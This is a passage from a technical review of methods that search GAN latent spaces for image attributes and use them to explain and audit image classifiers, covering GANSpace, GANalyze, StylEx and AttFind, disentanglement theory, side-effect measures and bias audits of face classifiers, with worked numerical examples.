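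−log(S / D)

S is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the changes that the same direction causes in the other codes, and D is the same sum over the changes that all other directions cause. The term s is the cosine between the two changes, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly high cosines count. With two codes, two directions and τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.69 if every cosine is 0.5. It falls to −0.91 if the cosine is 0.9 for the same direction and 0.1 for different ones. A direction may also be a small network that adapts the step to each code.

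Yüksel and colleagues showed edits of one bird class to 100 people. When asked whether the change was meaningful, people answered "yes" for an average of 14.4 of the 32 directions (45 percent). The paper's headline figure of 82 percent also counts "maybe" answers and seems to come from the question of whether the change was obvious.

### Later methods and conflicting tests

Whether a direction mainly changes the attribute it is named after can depend on the test. Yüksel and colleagues found that moving StyleGAN2 faces one way along GANSpace's smile direction raised their average smile score from 0.74 to 0.99, and moving them the other way lowered it to 0.05. Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, measured how closely several attribute scores followed each step. For GANSpace's smile direction, age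 accounted for 53 percent of the total correlation and smiling for 0.5 percent. The tests used different scoring classifiers and may have used different step lengths, so it is hard to tell which result is right.

Vali and Bäckström's method fits a line of connected straight segments through the codes in W. Neighbouring corners of the line give similar images, so a user can look for two neighbours that differ mainly in, say, head rotation, and take the segment between them as a direction. The user still has to inspect the images and choose the layers, but can see roughly what a direction will do before trying it. Unlike PCA components, the segments don't have to be at right angles to each other.

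*Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) keeps GANSpace's sampling but replaces PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent as well as uncorrelated. Palaev et al. report better edits with less entanglement.

Recent work also looks for unlabelled directions in diffusion models. *SliderSpace* (2025) starts from a text prompt and learns controls whose effects are orthogonal in CLIP's feature space. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses SliderSpace instead of GANSpace, on the grounds that many GANSpace directions remain entangled. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) transfers directions from a GAN's StyleSpace to a diffusion model, which generates the image.

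### Medical scans, monkeys and painted objects

Searching without labels is attractive in medicine, where labelling takes experts' time. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) trained a GAN and a variational autoencoder on 246,016 slices from the chest CT scans of 1,010 patients, then applied Voynov and Babenko's method to both models.

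The search consistently found eight directions: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position in the image, thickness, breast size, and the position of the slice along the body. It found slice position even though the generators had been trained only on separate two-dimensional slices. None of the eight is a sign of disease, although the scans came from diagnosis and lung cancer screening. The generators produced images only 128 pixels wide, which may have been too coarse to show small nodules. The first author, who has no medical training, labelled the directions, and a radiologist might have recognised more. Schön and colleagues note that sorting many directions is slow, especially if a radiologist has to do it.

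Two recent studies used labels to locate what StyleGAN2 generators had learned without them. In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) trained a generator on 10,080 images of painted objects, covering every combination of three painting styles, 20 shapes, four lighting set-ups, seven levels of gloss and six colours. They then measured how much information each layer's code holds about each factor, given the others. Numbering the 16 layers from 0, they found shape and lighting in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, painting style in layer 8, and colour in layers 9 to 15. Gloss levels predicted from layer 6 had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true levels.

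This clean separation depended on preparing the data carefully. In an earlier dataset, each level of gloss came from a different hand-painted sphere, so gloss and brushstrokes varied together. A preliminary model trained on that dataset showed signs of grouping images by brushstroke instead of gloss.

In *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025) looked for style channels that move parts of a monkey's face. They sorted labelled expressions by whether the mouth was open or the eyes were closed, then used a version of the example-based channel search. The average of the top five channels for each movement separated the expressions across 20 test animals, and changing these channels opened the mouth or closed the eyes. They first had to add synthetic expressions to the training images because a model trained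 only on still photographs, mostly of neutral faces, could not reproduce closed eyes or open mouths well.

### Why a search without labels needs assumptions

In a disentangled code, each number controls a single attribute. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can reliably find such a code from unlabelled images without assumptions about both the model and the data. For any code with two or more independent numbers, they constructed infinitely many others that have the same distribution and produce the same images, but in which every number affects every attribute.

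Two numbers are enough to show why. Let a set how old a face looks and g how prominent its glasses are, and let both be independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

u = (a + g)/√2 and v = (a − g)/√2

The probability density of a and g depends only on a² + g², which equals u² + v². So u and v are also independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A second generator can recover a = (u + v)/√2 and g = (u − v)/√2 from u and v, then produce the same face as the first. The two generators produce the same images equally often, so we could not tell which one made them, even with unlimited images. But raising a by 1 in the first generator changes only age, while raising u by 1 in the second changes both age and glasses by 0.71.

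The proof extends this to other distributions. It converts each number to a normal one, rotates the code, and converts the result back.

A trained GAN can still have a direction for age despite the theorem. The second generator has one at (0.71, 0.71), which is not along an axis. A search can also inspect the generator's weights and the effects of edits, which contain more information than a set of images. SeFa, for example, would find the same image edits in both generators, because rotating the code rotates the eigenvectors with it.

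The theorem implies that we cannot tell from the images alone which directions correspond to the attributes people have in mind. The search therefore needs a rule, such as "largest change" or "easiest to tell apart", and the rule may be wrong for a given generator. In the SeFa example, the "largest change" rule picked out age and glasses together. If A had moved the output equally far in every direction, the rule would have given no way to choose between directions.

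Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. The models were variational autoencoders, so the results do not transfer directly to GANs. But Voynov and Babenko's method had a similar problem, because the reconstructor's accuracy could not replace the assessors' judgement.

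*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that the attributes can be recovered if they are statistically independent, their effects on the image are at right angles, and at most one has a normal distribution. This is compatible with the impossibility result, though the paper presents it as a challenge. The proof adds the kind of assumptions that Locatello and colleagues said were necessary. The rotated code above breaks the last condition, because both its numbers are normal. ICA relies on the same condition. Härkönen and colleagues found that the components of W are nearly independent but not quite normal, which may help explain why ICA improved on PCA.

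The celebrity photographs meet these conditions less well than the painted objects, whose dataset contained every combination of factors. In the photographs, age and glasses are correlated, and glasses and wrinkles change some of the same pixels around the eyes.

### What an auditor gets from such a search

GANSpace and SeFa list the directions that cause the largest changes first, which is unhelpful for explaining many classifiers. A good cat-or-dog classifier should ignore where the animal is and which way it faces, but GANSpace's early components tend to change both. A small cue that the classifier uses, such as glasses or a lesion, may come far down the list or have no direction of its own. Voynov and Babenko's method and LatentCLR do not rank directions by size, but they reward any distinctive effect, even one the target classifier ignores.

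A person must also sort the results. A face generator with 18 layers has 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, so with 512 components, GANSpace offers 87,552 possible edits, not counting different step lengths. Nobody looks at them all, so the attributes a user finds depend partly on where they look and what they recognise.

Once somebody has sorted the directions, however, auditors can reuse them for any classifier of the same kind of image. They can apply each direction to many images, run the target classifier, and rank the directions by how much they change its logit. This would expose a dependence on background, for example, if background is among the directions. It cannot expose a cue that the search missed, which is why StylEx uses the target classifier in both the generator's training and the search.

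## Finding the unknown attributes that a classifier uses

To find the attributes that matter to a particular classifier, we can use its score to guide the search. The earliest methods of this kind look for a single direction or path along which the score rises steadily. The images along such a path show how an image can change to score higher, but several attributes usually change at once, and later methods try to separate them.

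### One direction that raises a score

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used a GAN to investigate MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember a photograph. They kept MemNet and a BigGAN generator fixed and trained only a direction θ in the latent space. Let A be MemNet's score, z a random code, and y the class of object that BigGAN should draw. Training minimises the average of

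[A(G(z + αθ, y)) − A(G(z, y)) − α]²

where α is the change in score that we ask for. If an image scores 0.6 and α is 0.1, the edited image should score 0.7. Training used 400,000 random codes, with α between −0.5 and 0.5. Because y stays the same, the edit can't raise the score by turning a tree into a person, although people are more memorable than trees.

On 1,500 new images, the score rose by 0.68 for each unit of α, so the edits achieved about two-thirds of the change requested. As the score went up, objects became larger, rounder or squarer, and moved towards the centre. The pictures also became brighter, more colourful and often less cluttered.

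Goetschalckx and colleagues used a memory game to test whether people respond to the same things as MemNet. Online workers watched a series of 215 images, each for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key whenever they saw a repeat. Sixty of the images were test images that came back after 34 to 139 others, and no worker saw two versions of the same picture. People remembered images better at higher α, and according to the fitted model, the odds of recognising a repeat were about 2.2 times as high at α = 0.2 as at α = −0.2. In a separate test, workers were equally good at telling the generated images from real photographs at every value of α, so the more memorable images didn't stand out by looking more artificial.

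Goetschalckx and colleagues then asked how much of the effect came from object size. They trained another direction solely to enlarge the object, chose its range by eye to match the earlier changes in size, and ran the memory game again. Over the full range, the log-odds of recognition rose by about 0.18, compared with 0.77 for the memorability direction. Size alone explains perhaps a quarter of the effect, and the rest must come from other changes in the images.

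*Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) looks for several directions instead of one. It reports that the memorability score rises by 0.901 per unit of α, compared with 0.522 for GANalyze. This steeper rise doesn't show that each direction changes only one attribute. *CogBlender* (2026) addresses steering properties such as memorability in text-to-image models.

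### A path through the classifier's scores

GANalyze can edit only images from its own generator, because it has no encoder. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) trains an encoder and a generator together, so its method works on real photographs. The method produces a series of images in which the classifier's probability rises in steps from near 0 to near 1.

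They divide the probability range into equal bins. With steps of δ = 0.1 there are ten. The generator receives the encoded photograph E(x) and the number of the bin that the edited image should fall into:

x′ = G(E(x), c)

where c is the bin that contains f(x) + δ, and f(x) is the classifier's probability for the original. Training combines four requirements:

- A discriminator, which also sees the bin number, must find the edited image realistic for that bin.
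- The classifier's probability for the edited image must be close to f(x) + δ.
- When the requested bin is the one the photograph already occupies, the generator must return the photograph unchanged.
- Editing an image and then editing it back must recover the original.

Training needs the classifier's gradients as well as its outputs. After training, each step for a new photograph takes a single pass through the network, with no search.

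Singla and colleagues compared their method with Joshi and colleagues' xGEMs, which used a variational autoencoder and gave blurry pictures. FID, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones, fell from 106.3 with xGEMs to 35.8 with the new method for a smile classifier, and from 117.9 to 53.4 for an age classifier. A face recognition network matched 85.3 percent of the new method's smile edits and 72.2 percent of its age edits to the original person, but none of the xGEMs edits.

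### Why one path mixes attributes

A path trained only to raise the score has no reason to keep attributes apart. Suppose that an age classifier's score is 2a + b, where a stands for wrinkles and b for glasses, and that we want a direction θ = (θₐ, θ_b) that raises the score by α when we take a step of α. GANalyze's loss is zero whenever

2θₐ + θ_b = 1

The direction (0.5, 0) changes only wrinkles and (0, 1) changes only glasses, so either would make a clear explanation. But training will tend to find (0.4, 0.2), which changes both and has the same loss. The gradient of the loss points along (2, 1) whatever the current θ, so gradient descent from a starting point near zero moves along that line until it reaches (0.4, 0.2). This direction changes every attribute in proportion to how strongly the classifier relies on it.

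If an edit adds both wrinkles and glasses to a face, an auditor can't tell whether the classifier uses both. It may use only wrinkles, with glasses appearing because the generator has learned to produce the two together.

Progressive exaggeration can also mix attributes because its discriminator learns what real images in each score bin look like. If people in high-scoring photographs often wear make-up, adding make-up can help an edited face resemble those photographs, even if the classifier ignores make-up. Requiring edits to be reversible doesn't prevent this.

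An experiment with a planted bias shows that people can find it hard to tell which attributes a mixed path changes. Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling person was a man, and another on balanced photographs. For the biased classifier, edits that removed a smile changed the apparent gender of 35 percent of the faces, and edits that added one changed 12 percent. For the balanced classifier, the figures were 8 and 7 percent. The biased classifier's edits therefore did change gender along with the smile, at least when they removed it. But when people looked at these edits and had to choose whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing, they chose "smile and gender" only 12.5 percent of the time. Singla and colleagues explain that the edits were subtle and spread over large regions of the face. The difference was much easier to see next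 to the balanced classifier's edits of the same photograph, which an auditor would not normally have.

### Searching at right angles to the label

One remedy is to exclude the attributes we already know from the search. In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu (2021) look for a direction w that changes the classifier's predictions and is roughly orthogonal to the direction of the attribute the classifier is supposed to predict. For a gender classifier, this should rule out the trivial answer that changing gender changes the prediction. They keep the generator and classifier fixed.

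From a random code, they take N steps along w, generate an image at each step, and record the classifier's probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. The search then minimises

−log[(|p₂ − p₁| + … + |p_N − p_{N−1}|) / (N − 1)] + λ(|w·w_t| + Σ|w·w_k|)

The first part falls as the average change between neighbouring images grows. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the average change is 0.13 and this part equals 2.0. The second part penalises overlap with w_t, the direction of the target attribute, and with any other directions w_k the user already knows. These directions come from labelled images. The paper prints the penalty without absolute values, but without them the exact opposite of the target direction would score best, even though it changes the same attribute in reverse.

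Unlike GANalyze, this loss doesn't require the score to rise steadily. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 have an average change of 0.2 and would do better than the sequence above. The search can therefore find an attribute that matters at both extremes, such as lighting, which can be too dark or too bright, but the result can be harder to interpret.

Li and Xu first tried to make w exactly perpendicular to the target direction, but the search became too hard and failed to find the bias, so they penalized deviations from perpendicular instead. The penalty also helps when the bias and the target are correlated. For example, hair length and gender may have overlapping directions in a face generator, and a strict constraint would remove part of the hair-length direction along with gender.

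On two sets of simple images with planted biases, the directions Li and Xu found matched the true ones only weakly, with average cosines of 0.23 and 0.17 in latent spaces of only ten dimensions. A competing method called the Hessian Penalty, which looks for separate factors without the classifier's help, did as well or better on this measure, but its directions overlapped more with the target attribute. On the first set, Li and Xu's directions also changed the prediction about twice as much as the true bias direction did. They attribute this to their directions still mixing the bias with the target, since changing both together affects the classifier more than changing either alone.

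For gender classifiers trained on real faces, the average cosine was 0.06 on CelebA and 0.17 on FFHQ, another collection of portraits. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, so the CelebA result is barely better than chance. The FFHQ figure is the average of one good result, 0.28, and one poor one, 0.06.

These figures may understate how well the method works, because nobody knows the true bias of a classifier trained on real photographs. Li and Xu used as a reference whichever of age, smile, glasses and pose changed the prediction most. In all four combinations of classifier and generator, the direction they found changed the prediction more than this reference, so the direction may reflect some other bias. When they added those four attributes to the penalty, the search found lighting and a direction that made men balder and changed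 the length of women's hair. This last direction also changed some beards, which Li and Xu acknowledge as a failure to separate attributes.

The target direction isn't always necessary. A generator trained only on cats can't turn a cat into something else, so Li and Xu dropped the penalty for such generators. They found that a cat classifier's output depended on the shade of the fur, a bedroom classifier's on the number of beds, and a tower classifier's on whether the tower looked like the Eiffel Tower. People would be unlikely to propose any of these attributes in advance.

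### Training the generator with the classifier

Li and Xu's method can find only attributes that its fixed generator can produce. StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style*, removes this limit by training a StyleGAN2 for the classifier under study. It then searches the individual style channels, so it can return a list of separate attributes instead of one direction.

Training starts from a real image x. An encoder E turns it into a code w, and the classifier C gives its output C(x). StylEx joins the two into one longer list, and the learned formulas that normally turn w into style values now take in this list:

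s = M[E(x), C(x)] + b

where M is a matrix of learned weights and b a list of constants. From these style values the generator draws x′, a reconstruction of x. Each style channel can therefore depend directly on what the classifier thinks of the image, which encourages some channels to represent things that matter to it.

The training loss is a sum of four parts:

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

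L_adv is the usual adversarial loss and L_reg is StyleGAN2's path length penalty. The reconstruction loss is

L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁

It compares the pixels of the two images, then their appearance as measured by a perceptual distance called LPIPS, and finally their codes.

The last part, L_cls, compares the classifier's outputs for the two images by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

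L_cls = Σ p′ log(p′ / p)

Here p is the probability of a class for the original, p′ is its probability for the reconstruction, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the classifier gives a leaf a 90 percent probability of being sick. If the reconstruction gets 80 percent, the loss is 0.04. If it gets 10 percent, because the generator left out the brown spots, the loss is 1.76. The other losses may barely increase when such a small detail is missing.

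Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, faced the same problem with chest X-rays, where a GAN with an encoder may leave out small or unusual details such as a pacemaker. They added networks that outline the anatomy and detect foreign objects, and penalised reconstructions that lose either. This protects details chosen in advance. StylEx suits a search for unknown attributes better because it uses the classifier to determine which details matter.

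### The AttFind search

After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for the style channels that affect the classifier most. To explain the class "old", for example, it starts with a set of faces that the classifier labels "young" and proceeds as follows:

1. For every face, change one style channel up or down, generate the new image, and record the change in the logit for "old". Do this for every channel in both directions.
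2. Average the changes for each channel and direction over all faces.
3. Discard any channel for which both directions raise the average logit, since its effect is inconsistent.
4. Pick the channel and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove the faces whose logit rose by more than a threshold t when that channel changed. The channel counts as an explanation for them.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining faces, until none are left or the list has reached a chosen length.

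A small example with four faces, three channels and a threshold of 1 shows the effect of removing faces. The table gives the change in the logit for each channel's better direction.

| Channel | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 | Average, all faces | Average, faces 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.1 |

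AttFind picks A first because A has the highest average effect. A raises the logits of faces 1 and 2 by more than 1, so these faces leave the set. On faces 3 and 4, B's average effect is 0.85 and C's is 0.1, so AttFind picks B next, although C had the larger effect at the start. B explains face 3, but face 4 remains unexplained because no channel raises its logit by more than 0.2.

This keeps the list short and varied. If A and C both controlled wrinkles, listing C second would add little. But C might control grey hair, and the classifier might use grey hair and wrinkles on the same faces. An auditor who reads AttFind's list as a ranking by importance would then miss the second-strongest attribute. An easy fix is to keep the averages from the first round as well.

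Averages can also hide a rare cue. If one channel raises the logit by 5 on two faces out of 250 and does nothing to the others, its average effect is 0.04, far below that of a channel that adds 0.5 to every face. AttFind may select the first channel only after removing most of the faces, or never.

The search is expensive. For the 6,048 style channels that act on the feature maps of a large StyleGAN2, with two directions and 250 faces, the first round takes

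6,048 × 2 × 250 = 3,024,000

edited images, each of which has to go through the generator and the classifier. At 100 images a second, that would take more than eight hours. Later rounds need no new images, because removing faces changes only which of the stored values go into each average.

Van de Geijn and colleagues found StylEx hard to reproduce, partly because of its running time and gaps in the published description. Another replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, required new training code because the original was not available.

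StylEx can use its list of attributes in two ways to explain a single decision. It can test each attribute separately on the image and show those with the largest effect, which may differ from the attributes that matter most on average. Or it can combine attributes, adding at each step the one that shifts the logit most toward the other label given the changes already made, and stopping when the label flips. The second way helps when no single attribute is enough. For example, if a leaf has a logit of 3 for "sick" and three edits each lower it by 1.2, the label flips only after the third edit.

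### How often the attributes flip the classifier

*Explaining in Style* measures how many of 1,000 random images per classifier change class when StylEx edits up to ten attributes. It compares StylEx with two alternatives. The first runs AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier loss or the classifier's output as an input. The second applies the method of Wu and colleagues to an ordinary StyleGAN2, using labels to find the channels whose values differ most between the classes.

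| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, generator trained without the classifier | Channels chosen by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

On faces, nearly all the improvement comes from AttFind. Choosing channels by label flips 16.9 percent of the age classifier's decisions, and AttFind raises this to 93.0 percent without classifier-specific training. A channel can differ between old and young faces without affecting the classifier, which may ignore it or respond to something correlated with it. AttFind directly measures each channel's effect on the classifier. This also means the comparison favours AttFind, because it picks channels by almost exactly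 the quantity that the test measures, while Wu and colleagues designed their method for editing known attributes.

Anyone with a good face generator could therefore skip the special training. They could then explain a classifier even if its gradients are unavailable, because AttFind needs only logits. An auditor could also use one generator for several classifiers and compare their outputs on the same edited faces.

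The opposite happened with retinal scans, where the classifier looks for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling near the centre of the retina. When trained without the classifier, the generator produced only healthy eyes, and reconstructions of diseased eyes lost the signs of disease. No edit to a style channel could then change the classifier's decision, so the flip rate was zero however good the search was. Training with the classifier penalised reconstructions that lost these signs, so the generator learned channels that control them. Leaf images had a milder form of the same problem, since disease on a leaf can also be a small local detail.

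The low figure for cats and dogs has a different cause. The two animals differ in so many ways that changing ten of them usually leaves a cat looking like a cat to both the classifier and people. With 40 attributes, StylEx flips 94 percent of the images, which shows that the search does find cues the classifier uses, though each contributes only a little. People can't do much with a 40-part explanation, so for such a classifier it makes more sense to report how far each attribute moves the logit than whether the label flips.

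A high flip rate also doesn't mean that people can name what each channel controls. In a user study, people could usually tell StylEx's top attributes apart, but the study covered only six attributes per classifier. *Linking in Style* points out that inspecting features by eye is subjective and practical for only a few of them, which is a problem for any search through thousands of channels.

### Whether the generator exaggerates

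Flipping 100 percent of the decisions in the retinal result may be less impressive than it sounds. A generator trained using the classifier's output can learn to produce images that get whichever decision is requested. It may do this by drawing the classifier's cues more strongly than they ever appear in real images, or even by adding patterns that affect the classifier but that people can't see.

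L_cls does little to stop the generator from exaggerating the cues that the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier gives a diseased eye a probability of 90 percent, which is a logit of 2.2. If the generator draws the lesions too faintly and the reconstruction scores 50 percent, L_cls is 0.51. If it draws them so boldly that the reconstruction scores 99 percent, the logit more than doubles to 4.6, but L_cls is only 0.07. The divergence compares probabilities, which flatten out near 1, so L_cls penalises missing cues much more than exaggerated ones. It also doesn't measure whether the generator kept the right cue. If two signs of disease raise the logit equally, the generator can leave out one and double the effect of the other, and L_cls will be zero. Only the reconstruction and adversarial losses discourage these errors, and both are least sensitive to small details, which are the reason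 the classifier loss was needed.

There are several reasons to doubt the objection. L_cls trains the generator to match the classifier's output for the original image, not to maximize it, so it doesn't directly reward exaggeration. On faces, the generator trained without the classifier gave almost the same flip rates, and it cannot have learned to exaggerate for a classifier that wasn't used in its training. This is good evidence for the face results but not for the retina results, where that generator failed completely. Lang and colleagues report that the top attributes for the retina and leaf classifiers match known signs of disease. That makes invented patterns less likely, though a generator can also exaggerate a genuine sign.

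A more direct reply is to measure the attribute in edited and real images and compare the measurements. Singla and colleagues did this in 2019 for a classifier of enlarged hearts. They measured the heart in each chest X-ray before and after the edit, and found that it grew as the classifier's score rose, as expected. In X-rays edited to look healthy, heart sizes did not differ significantly from those in real healthy X-rays. In X-rays edited to show an enlarged heart, they differed significantly from those in real X-rays of enlarged hearts. Edits that enlarged the heart too much or too little would both produce such a difference, so the sizes themselves matter more than the significance test. Measuring the lesions that StylEx draws and comparing them with those in real diseased eyes would settle much of the doubt about the retinal classifier.

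## Measuring the classifier's response and checking that nothing else changed

Suppose we add glasses to a face to measure how much they affect an age classifier. The classifier's output may already have shifted when the generator reconstructed the photograph, and the edit may have changed more than the glasses.

### Three scores for each photograph

The procedure for one photograph is as follows:

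1. Run the target classifier on the original photograph.
2. Invert the photograph, redraw it from its code without any edit, and run the classifier on this reconstruction.
3. Apply the edit to the same code and run the classifier on the edited image.
4. Subtract the second score from the third.

If the classifier's probability of "old" is 0.30 for the photograph, 0.36 for its reconstruction and 0.52 for the edited image, the edit raised the probability by 0.16. Comparing the edited image with the photograph would give 0.22, but 0.06 of that comes from inversion error. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2022), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, avoid this error by comparing edited images with reconstructions, since both come from the same latent code.

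With StyleGAN2, both pictures should also use the same random noise. The generator takes in noise at every layer in addition to the code, and this noise determines small details of the hair, skin and background. When Wu and colleagues regenerated faces with new noise but the same style values, the logits of their scoring classifiers shifted slightly. An auditor can repeat this test with the target classifier to find out how much noise alone changes its score, and therefore how large a change must be to count as an effect of the edit.

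The 0.16 is the effect of the whole edit, which may change more than the glasses. Suppose the edit also raised the face's apparent age by 0.6 standard deviations, as measured by a scoring classifier, and a separate age edit raises the target classifier's score by 0.10 per standard deviation. Then about 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 of the effect may be due to age, which leaves about 0.10 for the glasses. This correction assumes that the two effects add and that the age edit didn't also add glasses.

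When the attributes' separate effects don't add up to their combined effect, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, can be used to divide the combined effect among them. It averages what each attribute adds over every possible order of making the changes. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.36 with neither change, 0.44 with glasses alone, 0.40 with the older face alone, and 0.52 with both. Glasses add 0.08 if they come first and 0.12 if they come second, so their share is 0.10. Age adds 0.04 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, so its share is 0.06.

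*Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues, 2022) applied this rule to a classifier of attractiveness. Changing five attributes of a StyleGAN2 face at once lowered the face's attractiveness score from 0.73 to 0.12. Adding baldness accounted for 0.34 of the drop and making the face look older for 0.28, while making it more masculine raised the score by 0.07. Five attributes give 32 combinations, so each face needs up to 32 images.

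The rule divides the effect correctly only if the editor can change each attribute separately. If the baldness edit also ages the face, the rule counts the effect of aging as part of the effect of baldness. Lahiri and colleagues say that preventing such unintended changes is future work.

### Attribute dependency

Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called attribute dependency to compare the side effects of editing methods. They first edit a face until the scoring classifier's logit for the target attribute has changed by a set amount. For every other attribute i, they then take the change in its logit, Δlᵢ, and divide it by σᵢ, the standard deviation of that logit over 500,000 generated faces. Attribute dependency is the average of

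|Δlᵢ| / σᵢ

over all the other attributes and all the test images. The paper prints the formula without the absolute value signs, but without them a rise in one attribute would cancel a fall in another.

Methods need to be compared at the same change in the target attribute, because otherwise one could score well by hardly editing the image. Wu and colleagues used bisection to find the step that produced this change in each face, and they used the same 3,000 faces for every method. Single style channels did better than InterFaceGAN's directions at every edit strength they tried. The channels also did better than GANSpace's components, whose lipstick edit changed the face's lightness and whose grey-hair edit aged the rest of the face. The channels also changed the person's identity the least, as measured by a face recognition network.

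An average over many attributes can hide a single large side effect. Wu and colleagues used 31 attributes, so an edit to one can also change the other 30. If adding glasses ages a face by 0.6 standard deviations and leaves the other 29 attributes unchanged, the average change is only 0.02. They therefore also report the largest change, which would be 0.6 in this example, and style channels did best on that measure too. For an audit, the largest change is more useful than the average. A full list of changes is better still, because a small change in an attribute that the target classifier relies on can matter more than a large change in one it ignores.

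The scoring classifiers are the method's weak point because they inherit the biases of their training photographs. The grey-hair classifier, for example, may miss grey hair on a woman. Wu and colleagues found that the change in a logit follows the visible change in the image better than the logit's sign does, so they measure only changes. But changes can also mislead. If the age-scoring classifier treats glasses as a sign of age, the face in the earlier example may look no older even though its age score rose by 0.6 standard deviations. Subtracting 0.06 would then understate the target classifier's reliance on glasses. Using a scoring classifier trained on different photographs or asking people how old the faces look may reveal the error.

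### Testing the editor

An auditor can also test an editor before using it on any target classifier. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives three tests from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's axioms for counterfactuals:

- Composition: setting an attribute to the value it already has should change nothing.
- Effectiveness: setting an attribute to a new value should give the image that value.
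- Reversibility: making an edit and then undoing it should return the original image.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) gives formulas for composition, reversibility and effectiveness. Let F(x; a, b) be the image that the editor produces when it changes the attributes of image x from a to b. The composition error is the pixel distance between x and F(x; a, a), and the reversibility error is the distance between x and F(F(x; a, b); b, a). The effectiveness error is the distance between b and the attributes that a scoring classifier estimates for F(x; a, b).

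Like the first two of the three scores, the composition test compares a photograph with its reconstruction, but it compares their pixels. Effectiveness covers both the attributes that should have changed and those that should have stayed the same. For the attributes that should have stayed the same, it measures much the same thing as attribute dependency. It also has the same weakness. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) calls the scoring classifiers "pseudo-oracles" and says effectiveness is typically the hardest of the three tests to measure without bias.

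*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that always returns the original image would get perfect scores for composition and reversibility. Neither score therefore means much without a measure of effectiveness. Reversibility, like StarGAN's cycle loss, also misses any side effect that disappears when the edit is undone.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* proposes stricter versions of the composition test. One checks whether making two edits in sequence gives the same image as making both at once. Edits along fixed latent directions always pass this test, because z + αn₁ + βn₂ is the same code whichever edit is added first. The test is more informative for trained editors such as StarGAN, which redraw the image with each edit.

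### Audits with generated faces

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, ran an early audit of this kind on a smile classifier trained on CelebA. Make-up and beards don't affect whether a face is smiling, so if the classifier responds consistently to them, that suggests a bias. For each attribute, they fitted a direction d using 800 latent codes from photographs with the attribute and 800 from photographs without it. They made smiles equally common in both groups so that moving along d would not also change the smile.

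They measured the classifier's response by averaging

f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

over random codes z, where f is the probability of a smile. All the test faces came from the GAN, so inversion error could not affect the result. They also counted the flips from "not smiling" to "smiling" separately from those in the other direction. This is a useful addition, because an edit that raises the score on half the faces and lowers it on the rest could have an average effect of zero.

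The average score changed roughly in proportion to the step size, and more steeply for faces whose scores started between 0.3 and 0.7. Edits of youth, blond hair, stubble and make-up barely changed the mouth's appearance, yet they flipped the classifier's answer for some faces.

Denton and colleagues say a large response could mean that the classifier is sensitive to the attribute or to something else the edit changed. Their make-up edit sometimes removed a beard or altered the hair. Error rates on real photographs can't distinguish between these explanations either, because make-up and gender are correlated in CelebA. Among people who were not smiling, the classifier wrongly detected a smile for 19.0 percent of those with heavy make-up and 12.3 percent of the others, and for 16.5 percent of the women and 11.9 percent of the men. Denton and colleagues proposed asking people which attributes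 they saw changing, but left that study to future work.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, based their audit of gender classifiers on human ratings. They fitted StyleGAN2 directions to people's ratings of 5,000 generated faces, because using a classifier's scores could have introduced its biases into the directions. They then generated eight matched faces from each of 1,000 starting points, one for every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. They call each set a transect.

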